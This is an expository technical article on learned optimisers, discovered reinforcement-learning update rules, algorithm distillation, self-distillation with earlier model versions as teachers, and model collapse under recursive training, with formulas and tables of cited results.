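Persistent evolution strategies (PES), which Vicol and colleagues introduced in 2021, make it possible to update $\phi$ during the run without the bias. PES divides the run into segments and draws a new random change $\epsilon$ for each one, while the weights carry over from segment to segment. With $P$ pairs of runs, the estimate from segment $k$ is

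$$\hat{g}_k = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \xi_k^{(i)}\Big(L_k^{(i)+} - L_k^{(i)-}\Big), \qquad \xi_k^{(i)} = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\epsilon_j^{(i)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical size of the random changes, and $L_k^{+}$ and $L_k^{-}$ are the losses in the segment when the changes are added and subtracted. Using the sum $\xi_k$ removes the bias. The loss in the tenth segment depends on all ten random changes, because the first nine affected the weights that segment started with. With segments of 50 steps, an inner run of 2,000 steps provides 40 updates of $\phi$ instead of one.

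### From small experiments to VeLO

Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues wrote about learned learning rules for neural networks in 1990. The modern line of work starts with the 2016 paper *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, by Andrychowicz and colleagues. Their optimiser was an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next, which they applied to each weight separately and trained by backpropagation through the inner runs. Early successes were on fairly small problems. Later designs added a second network to coordinate updates within a layer, and some researchers replaced backpropagation with evolution strategies.

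With VeLO, released in 2022, Google researchers tried to solve the remaining problems through scale. A program created VeLO's training tasks by sampling a type of model, a dataset, a loss function and a size. For each weight matrix, one LSTM generates the parameters of the tiny networks that update the individual weights. Meta-training used evolution strategies on complete inner runs. It took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months.

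Metz and colleagues then tested VeLO on 83 small tasks similar to those in meta-training. They tuned Adam's learning rate for each task and measured how many steps it needed to reach the loss VeLO reached in 10,000. Adam needed more steps on every task. It needed over four times as many on about half of the tasks and over 16 times as many on 14%. VeLO also usually beat NAdamW, a more flexible relative of Adam, for which the researchers tried 1,000 settings per task.

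VeLO did much less well in an independent test. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, compared it with five standard optimisers at their default settings on four larger tasks from the MLCommons benchmark. After a fixed number of steps, VeLO had the lowest training loss on only one of the four tasks. On ImageNet its training loss was more than twice Adam's, although its validation loss was the lowest. It also did not consistently reach a set loss faster than the other optimisers.

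Rezk and colleagues also dispute the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. The user has to specify in advance how many steps the run will last, and VeLO's performance depends heavily on this number. When they entered 75% of the time allowed by the benchmark, VeLO reached the training target on an advertising dataset, but with 100% it ran out of time. On a dataset of molecules, it reached the target with 100% but not with 75%.

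These results weaken the case that training VeLO saves compute overall. If VeLO halved the compute needed for every later run, it would have to be used on runs that would otherwise take a total of 8,000 TPU-months to save as much compute as its own training used. It would have to make these savings reliably on tasks unlike those it was meta-trained on, because the original tasks already have trained models.

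### Meta-training in a few hours

In 2026, three new optimisers used a tiny fraction of VeLO's compute. One is Celo2. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) describes another, ELO, a meta-training method whose best version uses Celo2's network. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) describes the third.

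| Optimiser | Meta-training | Comparison with standard optimisers |
|---|---|---|
| VeLO | about 4,000 TPU-months | well ahead on small familiar tasks, mixed on larger ones |
| Celo2 | 4.5 GPU-hours | ahead of tuned AdamW on language models, level with tuned Muon |
| ELO with Celo2's network | under 7 GPU-hours | ahead of tuned AdamW; ahead of tuned Muon on two language models, behind on the largest |
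| Choi and colleagues | 0.87 GPU-hours | mostly ahead of Adam at its default settings |

AdamW is the version of Adam that most laboratories use for large models. Muon, a newer hand-designed optimiser, averages the gradients of a weight matrix and then orthogonalises the result, so the update has about the same strength in every direction.

VeLO learns both the direction of each update and how the step size should change during a run, but the learned step-size schedule transfers badly. Celo2's main change was to learn only the direction and leave the step size to the user. It also rescales the network's output so that the update to each weight matrix always has the same typical size. In a test on a language model with 30 million weights, this rescaling lowered the validation loss from 3.96 to 3.81. Celo2 also orthogonalises its updates, as Muon does.

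Its meta-training used only four image classification tasks, all on 8-by-8-pixel images. To make the tasks more varied, Moudgil and colleagues multiplied the starting weights by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000. Without this step, the 30-million-weight language model ended at 4.42 instead of 3.81, a far bigger difference than the rescaling made. The variety of the runs therefore mattered more than their realism, at least on this task.

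Celo2 remained stable on a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than any network in its meta-training, and outperformed AdamW and VeLO. On ImageNet, it ran for 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as its longest inner run, and reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half the steps. On three Atari games, it matched a well-tuned AdamW, while VeLO stopped improving at much lower scores.

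Moudgil and colleagues compared Celo2 with Muon on a language model with 124 million weights. They set up Celo2 so that the only difference was that it orthogonalised the output of its learned network, while Muon orthogonalised an average of past gradients. Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but the final losses were almost the same, at 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. The learned network therefore made little difference to the final loss, and a large share of Celo2's advantage over AdamW probably comes from hand-designed techniques. Celo2 also needs more memory than Adam, and orthogonalisation makes its steps take about 1.3 times as long.

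ELO is designed to make learned update rules work over long runs. Meta-training normally starts each inner run from random weights, so the rule is trained mostly on the early steps, which are easy to learn. Small errors accumulate and cause failures in later steps, where the rule has had little training. ELO therefore saves the state in which an inner run had its lowest loss and starts later runs from that state 80% of the time.

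On its own, this made meta-training unstable, because a poor rule had to handle difficult late stages from the start. Huang and colleagues therefore used a hand-designed optimiser to guide the early part of meta-training. At first the inner run follows this optimiser's updates, and meta-training rewards the learned rule for matching their direction and size. The learned rule then gradually takes over, and by the end meta-training uses only the loss of the inner run.

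ELO greatly improved a simple learned optimiser that lacked Celo2's additions. An ImageNet transformer trained with this optimiser reached 32.1% accuracy without ELO and 75.2% with it, compared with 74.0% for tuned AdamW. Celo2's result rose from 75.9% to 76.4%. Part of the benefit came from imitating the expert, so the final rule was not learned entirely by trial and error in the inner runs. Muon had the lowest loss on the 1.3-billion-weight language model. The researchers acknowledge that their optimisers transfer less well across model sizes than the best hand-designed ones, and suggest that larger-scale meta-training could help.

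### How far back should an optimiser look?

The optimiser by Choi and colleagues allows a more direct test of the value of a run's own history. Its memory consists of averages over separate periods. The first slot holds the newest gradient, and the next ones hold averages of up to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 older gradients. Six slots cover 63 steps, and 17 slots cover 131,071. For each group of up to 256 weights, a network with about 37,000 parameters gives every slot $S_h$ a coefficient $\alpha_h$, and the update is

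$$\Delta\theta = -\sum_h \alpha_h S_h$$

With momentum, the influence of old gradients always fades at the same rate, but this network can change the weighting at every step and for every group.

The meta-training used four networks with fewer than 10,000 weights each. On BERT-Tiny, a small language model, the learned optimiser reached a validation loss of 3.46, compared with 3.81 for Adam. When it could use gradients from only the last 63 steps, the loss was 3.82, so its whole advantage depended on older gradients. On the other tasks, the longer memory made little or no difference. A small GPT model reached a loss of 4.25 with the long memory, 4.26 with the short one and 4.27 with Adam. Across nine graph-network tests, both versions averaged about 76.5% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for Adam.

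All the standard optimisers ran at their default settings, which suits a test of convenience but probably overstates the learned optimiser's advantage. On the GPT model, each of its steps took 2.3 times as long as Adam's, and its stored averages took up 466 megabytes instead of 55. Its loss was only 0.4% lower, so Adam might well have done better with the same amount of time.

### Optimisers that train themselves

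The outer loop also needs an optimiser, usually Adam. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) used learned optimisers in both the inner and outer loops. They started with a population of ten randomly initialised learned optimisers, which trained one another and themselves.

About every three hours, the system compared two randomly chosen members of the population on 100 tasks. It kept the parameters of the better one and the choice of optimiser used to train it. Half the time, it then assigned a different member as the trainer.

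At first the optimisers diverged or learned very slowly, because a random rule is bad at training another random rule. After several days they performed about as well as Adam with one learning rate for all tasks. Their own training then sped up, and they eventually outperformed Adam with its learning rate tuned for each task.

This comes close to self-reference in the strict sense, because a learned update rule changes its own parameters. However, people designed the selection procedure and it stayed fixed. Without it, nothing would have favoured the better optimisers in the random early stage. The experiment ran for ten days on 500,000 processor cores, or about 120 million core-hours. The study reports results only for the kinds of task used in training. It also has no parallel population trained by Adam, so it shows that the loop can start and accelerate, but not that it is faster than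 training with Adam. A later section covers networks that contain their own update rule and need no separate outer optimiser.

### Learning a rule for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives rewards. The data contain no correct answers, so the learning rule has to create targets from experience. DQN, a standard algorithm from 2015, uses a rule that people derived by hand. It trains an agent to predict the future reward of each action, and the target for each prediction is the reward the agent has just received plus its estimate of future reward from the next state.

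Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, learned such a rule from toy environments and found that it could also train agents on Atari games, though not at the level of the best methods. DiscoRL, from Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, extends the approach to complex environments. A meta-network takes the place of the hand-written rule:

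1. An agent plays and produces action probabilities $\pi$ and an additional set of predictions $y$. Nobody specifies in advance what these additional predictions mean.
2. The meta-network reads the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets $\hat{\pi}$ and $\hat{y}$.
3. The agent changes its weights so that its outputs move towards the targets.
4. After some updates, the system measures how much reward the agent now obtains. It then computes how the meta-network should change to increase that reward.

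If $D$ measures the distance between an output and its target, the inner and outer steps are

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\big[D(\hat{\pi}, \pi) + D(\hat{y}, y)\big], \qquad \phi' = \phi + \eta'\,\nabla_\phi J(\theta')$$

where $J$ is the agent's expected reward. The parameters $\phi$ affect $J$ only through the targets, so the meta-network improves when its targets make agents learn better. Hundreds of agents in different environments share one meta-network. After this discovery phase, its parameters stay fixed while it trains new agents from scratch.

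The system discovered the first rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. davidlxu (2026) reports in personal notes on the work, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, that Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, higher than any earlier hand-designed rule. The score is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. On the usual scale for these games, 0 stands for random play and 1 for a human player. The test used new agents, but the games were the same ones used to discover the rule.

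Results on other benchmarks are better evidence of transfer. Oh and colleagues applied Disco57 unchanged to ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and to DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. They then added both to the training environments and discovered a second rule, Disco103. They tested the two rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, games that were not used to discover either rule. Across these benchmarks, the discovered rules beat the best existing methods or were competitive with them, and Disco103 performed better than Disco57.

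Performance rose with the number, variety and difficulty of the environments, and also with the total amount of experience, so the Disco103 results don't isolate the effect of variety. The agents' predictions, which had no predefined meaning, came to partly anticipate large rewards and how varied the agent's later actions would be. The search is limited to a space of rules that people designed, and it can only improve a rule by small steps within that space.

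### Random games and learning partners

DiscoRL takes a lot of computation. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, and that Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps of play. Gaspard tried to replace the human-made games with artificial ones that take little computation to run. In these games, random neural networks determine what each action does and how much reward it brings. Gaspard kept only games in which an ordinary learning agent could beat simple strategies such as repeating one action. Discovery used 16 of these games and 225 million steps, less than 1% of the steps used for Disco57.

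The resulting rule, GREMLIN, did better than the same meta-network with its initial random parameters on all 26 test games. Four of these were new random games. There it achieved on average 96% of DQN's improvement over random play. On six games designed by people, the gains were less regular:

| Average score | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | -499 | -227 | -97 | -82 |
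| LunarLander | -185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.42 | 3.48 | 1.55 | 9.18 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN scored lower than DQN on all six, and its results varied widely. On Space Invaders, three of five agents scored between 271 and 284, while the other two scored 19 and 34. There was only one discovery run, so it is unclear how reliably random games produce a useful rule.

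In the table, Disco103 lost to DQN on four of the six games. This doesn't contradict the results of Oh and colleagues, because the conditions were very different. The agents in the table were small, received the contents of the game's memory instead of images, and trained for four million steps rather than 200 million. A rule that excels with large agents and long training may not be the best choice for small agents trained briefly.

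Disco103 was also learned in environments with no other learning agents. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) used it to train agents that had to cooperate with another learning agent. In a short navigation experiment, the team's return rose by 1.07. But when they paired the trained agent with its partner's original, untrained version, the return was 0.12 lower than before training, a decline that the team's return did not show.

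The hand-designed method MAPPO also had this weakness. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, its agents did well with their usual partners but scored 2.99 with unfamiliar ones, compared with 9.96 for agents from Disco103. In the navigation task, Disco103 overtook MAPPO when training ran eight times as long.

Meta-gradients are only one way to find such rules. Goldie and colleagues compared several approaches, including evolution strategies and language models that propose new algorithms as code. The language models found effective algorithms in relatively few trials if they started from a good existing one. Copying a learned algorithm into a second network sometimes improved the algorithm without further experience in the environment. Turning a learned algorithm into a readable formula worked poorly when it had a memory or many inputs.

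### Learning from records of learning

In all these systems, the learned rule changes the weights of another model. Algorithm distillation, which Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2022, instead trains a transformer on records of other agents' learning. The transformer can then improve at a new task while its weights stay fixed.

The method begins with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which trains separate agents on many related tasks. The system records everything each agent observes, does and receives as a reward, from its first clumsy attempts to its final skilled ones. The transformer reads a stretch of this record and learns to predict the agent's next action. For a record with observations $o_t$, actions $a_t$ and rewards $r_t$, it minimises

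$$-\sum_t \log P_\theta\big(a_t \mid o_1, a_1, r_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, o_t\big)$$

The stretch, called the context, has to cover several attempts at the task. Suppose an agent has to find a hidden goal in a dark room. Within a single attempt, its actions show only how good it is at that moment. Over several attempts, they show it searching at random, finding the goal once and then returning to it more often. To predict the later actions well, the transformer has to infer from the earlier rewards where the goal is and how far the agent has progressed in learning to reach it.

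On a new task, the transformer chooses the actions itself, and its attempts and rewards fill the context. It continues the pattern from its training, so its later attempts tend to be better than its earlier ones. Laskin and colleagues found this improvement in several environments, including some with rare rewards and some with images as input. The transformer needed less experience than the algorithm it had learned from. One reason can be that the training data leave out some of the attempts. Each remaining attempt is then a larger advance on the last, and the transformer learns to improve at that faster pace.

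Transformers trained only on the behaviour of finished agents did not improve in this way. Their training data showed good behaviour on each agent's own task, but lacked the full record's examples of how behaviour changes after success and failure.

Later work found several limits. In 2025, Son and colleagues reported that the transformers inherit weaknesses of the algorithms they imitate, above all their slow improvement. To address this, they trained the transformer to also predict the results of possible actions, so that it could plan ahead instead of only continuing the pattern. Sinii and colleagues pointed out that the original method cannot handle a new set of actions without retraining, and developed a version that can.

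Complete learning records are also difficult to collect, but Zisman and colleagues showed that artificial records can replace them. They took an existing policy, a fixed way of choosing actions, and mixed in many random actions at first, then gradually fewer. The resulting sequences look like learning, although no agent learned anything while producing them. Transformers trained on these sequences still improved within their context, and could end up better than the policy used to generate the data. The training data therefore has to show attempts that get steadily better, but it doesn't have to come from a real training run.

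## Earlier versions of a model as teachers

Ordinary distillation needs only the outputs of a finished teacher, which is much less of the training record than algorithm distillation needs. When the teacher is an earlier version of the student, its only information comes from the data and its own computation, yet the student often outperforms it.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

A classifier computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for every class and turns the scores into probabilities:

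$$p_i^{\tau} = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is normally 1. Suppose a picture of a cat gets scores of 6 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%. At a temperature of 3, they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, so the difference between the two wrong answers has more influence on a student trained to match these probabilities.

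That difference matters because it reflects how the teacher generalises. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the example of a BMW, which a good classifier is very unlikely to mistake for a garbage truck but still far more likely to mistake for a garbage truck than for a carrot. The label "BMW" contains nothing of the kind. The usual distillation loss combines the label $y$ with the teacher's probabilities $q$, which are called soft targets:

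$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(y, p) + \alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(q^{\tau}\,\|\,p^{\tau})$$

The cross-entropy CE is the ordinary loss on the label, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the student's probabilities $p$ are from the teacher's. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The factor $\tau^2$ compensates for the gradients from soft targets shrinking in proportion to $1/\tau^2$. After training, the student uses a temperature of 1. Other forms of distillation match internal features instead of outputs.

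Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on MNIST digits, and it made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when it learned from labels alone, and 74 when it also learned to match the large network's outputs at a temperature of 20. The comparison somewhat favours distillation, because the large network was trained with strong regularisation and shifted copies of the images, and the small network was trained with neither.

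In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. This left the student's general tendency to answer "3" much too low, but once they raised it, the student classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits.

Hinton and colleagues also distilled ten speech recognition models, which differed only in their random starting weights, into a single model the same size as each of them. A model trained in the ordinary way classified 58.9% of short audio frames correctly. The ten models together reached 61.1%, and the distilled model reached 60.8%. Learning from earlier runs on the same data therefore produced a better model than ordinary training did at the same size.

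### Born-again networks

A single earlier run can be enough to serve as the teacher. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained a network until it converged, then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from new random weights, on the first one's outputs. They then trained a third on the second one's outputs, and so on. The table gives the networks' error rates on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, for four versions of DenseNet, a type of image classifier.

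| Network | Weights | Trained on labels | First student | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 6.3 million | 18.25% | 17.61% | 17.22% | 16.59% |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 16.1 million | 17.69% | 16.62% | 16.44% | 16.72% |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 22.4 million | 17.16% | 16.26% | 16.30% | 15.5% |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 50.4 million | 16.87% | 16.13% | 16.13% | not trained |

All 11 students did better than the network trained on labels, but the later generations improved irregularly, partly because of chance. For the smallest network, training another student from the original teacher with a different random seed gave an error of 16.95% instead of 17.61%, a difference as large as a typical step between generations.

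The results were weaker on CIFAR-10, where five of eight students beat their teachers and three were slightly worse. Two language models also improved. The larger one's perplexity on a standard collection of news text fell from 71.9 to 68.6, but only when the student learned from the true next words as well as the teacher's outputs. Furlanello and colleagues suggest that the true words were needed because the language models, unlike the image classifiers, were far from fitting their training data perfectly.

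A network can improve even when its teacher is less accurate than it is. DenseNet-90-60 had an error of 17.69% when it learned from labels, and 16.79% when it learned from a different kind of network whose own error was 19.08%. But with a much less accurate teacher, whose error was 30.05%, the student's error rose to 24.93%.

### Why a copy can beat the original

If a worse teacher can help, the student must be gaining something other than better answers. Furlanello and colleagues tested two possible explanations by removing parts of the teacher's output. Averaged over the four DenseNets, the error fell from 17.5% with labels to 16.5% with the teacher's full output. It fell only to 17.1% when they shuffled the probabilities of the wrong classes, which removes information about how classes resemble each other. It fell to 17.4% when they used only the teacher's confidence, to weight the labelled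 examples. Resemblances between classes therefore seem to account for more than half of the gain, although the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds.

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, offer a mathematical explanation that does not involve classes at all. They analyse kernel regression, which predicts a number for a new point from its similarity to the training points. A penalty $c$ discourages complicated functions. One can split the training targets into components, each a pattern across the training points with an eigenvalue $d$. A large eigenvalue means that the model can represent the pattern cheaply, and this is usually the case for smooth patterns. Fitting the model multiplies each component by

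$$\frac{d}{d+c}$$

In self-distillation, each fit uses the previous fit's predictions as its targets, so the model shrinks every component again. With a penalty of 1, each fit multiplies a component with eigenvalue 9 by 0.9 and one with eigenvalue 1 by 0.5. If the first component is a real pattern of size 1 and the second is noise of size 0.5, the squared error is the square of the missing signal plus the square of the remaining noise.

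| Number of fits | Share left, eigenvalue 9 | Share left, eigenvalue 1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.052 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.077 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.001 | 0.424 |

One round of distillation after ordinary training removes more noise than signal, so the error falls. Little noise remains after that, and further rounds keep shrinking the signal.

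A stronger penalty in a single fit would also reduce the noise, but in this example the best single fit, with a penalty of about 1.7, has an error of 0.060, which is worse than two fits with a penalty of 1. Repeated multiplication widens the gap between the two components more than a larger penalty does. Distillation biases the student towards smooth patterns without giving it any new information. This bias helps only if the smooth patterns are the real ones, because distillation removes fine detail even when it is real.

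In their analysis, Mobahi and colleagues choose a new penalty each round to bring the training error to a set tolerance. The targets shrink from round to round until predicting zero everywhere is within the tolerance, at which point the solution collapses. They prove a lower bound on the number of rounds before this happens, and their experiments with deep networks were consistent with the theory.

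### Teachers from the same run

Every born-again generation requires a full training run. Taking the teacher from an earlier stage of the current run takes less compute. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) use such teachers when text is scarce and compute is plentiful. They trained a language model with 1.8 billion weights on only 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), for a total of 256 epochs across two parallel runs.

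Every two epochs, the learning rate fell from high to low, and the program saved a snapshot before raising the rate again. After eight of these cycles, each new snapshot also learned from the one before it, with a weight of 0.45 on the teacher and 0.55 on the text. Mandal and colleagues call this chain distillation. The final predictor, a weighted average of all 128 snapshots, had a validation loss of 3.003. The same procedure without chain distillation reached 3.028, and an ensemble of eight separately trained models reached 3.048 in the same number of epochs.

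Repeated runs differed by only about 0.001, so the effect of distillation is probably real. But the test doesn't show how much a single snapshot improved, because it measured the whole ensemble. Distillation also made consecutive snapshots more alike, which normally weakens an ensemble. The comparison leaves out the computation needed for the teacher's predictions.

*Model Annealing* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani and Abouzadeh, 2026) uses all the earlier snapshots as teachers instead of only the latest. It divides a run into four episodes, each starting with a high learning rate and ending with a low one. In the last episode, half the weight goes to the newest snapshot and a quarter to each of the two older ones. The student also learns to match these teachers on slightly altered images, chosen because the student and teachers disagree about them.

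The researchers tested this on three image datasets with different amounts of labelled data. For three types of network trained with AdamW, model annealing beat ordinary training in 28 of 33 configurations, by 1.3 percentage points on average. Giving ordinary training twice as many steps didn't help these networks. For a ResNet-18 trained with plain gradient descent and momentum, model annealing lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. A comparison with the same learning-rate schedule but no teachers showed that the schedule caused this drop, because the ResNet-18 lost most of what it had fitted when the learning rate was raised again. Learning from the snapshots itself helped all four types of network.

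The older snapshots added almost nothing to accuracy. Snapshot distillation, a 2019 method that uses only the latest snapshot, was just as accurate on the AdamW networks and took 1.3 times as long as ordinary training rather than 2.7 times. The older snapshots helped by reducing overconfidence. When labels were few and each snapshot learned only from the one before it, the student became more overconfident with every episode. The older snapshots and the altered images each prevented most of this, and together they prevented all of it.

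The same study gives an idea of how much a network's own past helps it compared with new information. With 10% of the CIFAR-100 labels, model annealing improved the AdamW networks by 2.4 points on average, while a teacher that had trained on all the labels improved them by 7.8 points.

In *VISTA*, Corn and Weinshall (2026) found that networks finish ordinary training with errors on many validation images that they had classified correctly earlier. Some of these earlier successes must be luck, but others may reflect features that the network has since lost. VISTA therefore uses earlier checkpoints as teachers. It sorts them by validation accuracy and weights each one by the number of images it gets right that no better checkpoint does. If the best checkpoint is right on 80 of 100 images, the next adds 10 and a third adds 5, their weights are 80/95, 10/95 and 5/95.

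On CIFAR-100, VISTA raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 78.7% to 80.3%. With 40% of the training labels replaced by random wrong ones, it raised accuracy from 59.4% to 69.8%. A network trained on many wrong labels first learns the general patterns and later memorises the errors, so an early checkpoint is an especially useful teacher. The earlier checkpoints may not account for all of the gain, because VISTA uses the validation labels after every epoch to choose its teachers, while the baseline uses them only to decide when to stop.

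### Language models as their own teachers

With a language model, the teacher and the student can have the same weights and different prompts. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, give the teacher a worked example $c$ of how to answer a question $x$, while the student sees only the question. Training goes as follows:

1. The student writes an answer $y$ to the question.
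2. At every position in that answer, both models compute probabilities for the next token.
3. The student changes its weights so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.

The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\phi}(\cdot\mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the weights of the student and the teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues derive the method with this form of the divergence, but the reverse form, which swaps student and teacher, worked better in practice. The method is on-policy, which means that the student learns from text it has written itself. It gets corrections in the situations that its own mistakes lead to, and these may never occur in an expert's answers.

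On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the problems without examples and 100% with them, so the prompted model was a good teacher. In another experiment, the model had to learn about natural disasters that happened after its original training. After self-distillation, it answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on question–answer pairs. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, the scores were 98% and 80%. The student also lost less of its earlier abilities. A student trained on a fixed set of the same teacher's answers did worse than the on-policy student, so the quality of the teacher doesn't explain all of the gain.

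In self-distillation, the new facts and skills come from the examples in the prompt. The model contributes the ability to use them, which smaller models often lack. On science questions, self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a three-billion-parameter model, but scored four points higher with seven billion parameters and seven points higher with 14 billion. It used about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and took four times as long.

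In *B-OPSD* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the teacher reads a short brief written by the model itself for each mathematics problem, instead of outside examples. The brief gives relevant principles and likely pitfalls but no solution. For Qwen3-1.7B, this raised average accuracy on three competition benchmarks from 37.1% to 41.9%, compared with 40.9% when the teacher had reference solutions instead. The reported gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tested four checkpoints from each training run and kept the best score on each benchmark.

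### How often to refresh the teacher

As the student improves, its teacher can fall behind. One remedy is to update the teacher with the student's new weights from time to time. Two studies from 2026 compared schedules for these updates. One is the work by Shenfeld and colleagues just described. The other, *Spatial-OPSD* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), trained Qwen3-VL-4B to answer questions about the positions of objects in images. Its teacher also received depth and distance measurements from other software. Before training, the model scored 35.1% on SPAR-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning.

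| Teacher's weights | Shenfeld and colleagues | Liu and colleagues, rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at the starting model | stable, but weaker results | 44.8%, 44.2%, 43.2% |
| Replaced by the student's after every step | unstable | 0% in round 1 |
| Moving average of the student's | stable, best results | not tested |
| Replaced by the student's after every round | not tested | 44.8%, 47.5%, 47.6% |

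Constantly refreshing the teacher fails because it creates a feedback loop. With a frozen teacher, a chance shift in the student's probabilities increases the loss, and training pushes the student back. If the teacher copies the student after every step, the shift becomes part of the target, so nothing corrects it and later steps can amplify it.

Using a moving average of the student's weights as the teacher slows this loop down. The average is computed the same way momentum averages gradients. If the newest weights count for 1% of the average, a chance shift in a single step moves the teacher by only 1% of that shift, while an improvement that lasts for several hundred steps reaches the teacher almost completely. Updating the teacher only after a whole round has a similar effect, because the target stays fixed within the round.

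The evidence for round-by-round refreshing is limited to one model, one benchmark and one random seed, and the third round added only 0.2 points. Liu and colleagues also applied three rounds to a larger model that already specialised in spatial questions. Its average over five benchmarks rose from 53.5% to 54.8%, but they did not compare schedules on that model.

Xu and colleagues passed on the student's progress while keeping the teacher's weights frozen. Every 25 updates, a newly saved student checkpoint took over writing the briefs. This raised average accuracy by a further 0.7 to 1.0 points for three sizes of Qwen3, compared with using briefs the starting model had written in advance.

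### The objection from model collapse

Long chains of teachers and students seem to risk a gradual loss of quality. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that generative models deteriorate when each generation trains on the outputs of the previous one, an effect they called model collapse. The rare parts of the original data disappear first, and behaviour then drifts "toward degenerate approximations", as *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarises the result.

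The simplest case is a bell curve. Take $n$ samples from a Gaussian distribution, estimate its mean and variance, draw $n$ new samples from the estimated distribution, throw away the old ones and repeat. The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is slightly too low on average, so after $k$ generations

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2] = \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)^{k}\,\sigma_0^2$$

With 100 samples per generation, an average of about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations. A typical chain keeps only about 13%, but a few chains with unusually high variance pull the average up.

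Rare items disappear in a similar way. A word that makes up 1% of a text has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 words. If the next model learns only from that sample, the word is lost permanently. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the time until a simple model forgets a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. The paper concludes that forgetting takes a long time if every generation has many samples. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports an argument that languages with little available text and marginalised communities are often in the rare parts of the data, and so may be affected earlier and more severely.

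Whether a chain collapses depends on what each generation trains on. Suppose it estimates only a mean, from samples with a variance of 1:

| What each generation trains on | Squared error of the estimated mean |
|---|---|
| $n$ new samples, with all older data discarded | $k/n$ after $k$ generations, without limit |
| New samples only, but twice as many each time | at most $2/n$ |
| All earlier data, including the original, plus $n$ new samples | at most about $1.64/n$ |

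*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) derives the second result and attributes collapse to the randomness that each round of sampling adds. Larger samples add less randomness but soon become impractical to generate.

Much less error builds up when the old data is kept. In generation $k$, only one part in $k$ of the data is new, so the new sampling error shrinks to $1/k$ of its size and its square to $1/k^2$. The sum $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ never exceeds 1.645. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) makes this argument for accumulating data and proves a similar bound for linear regression. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found only minor deterioration when they kept a tenth of the original text in every generation. Keeping the data limits the error but doesn't eliminate it, since the original $n$ samples alone give an error of $1/n$.

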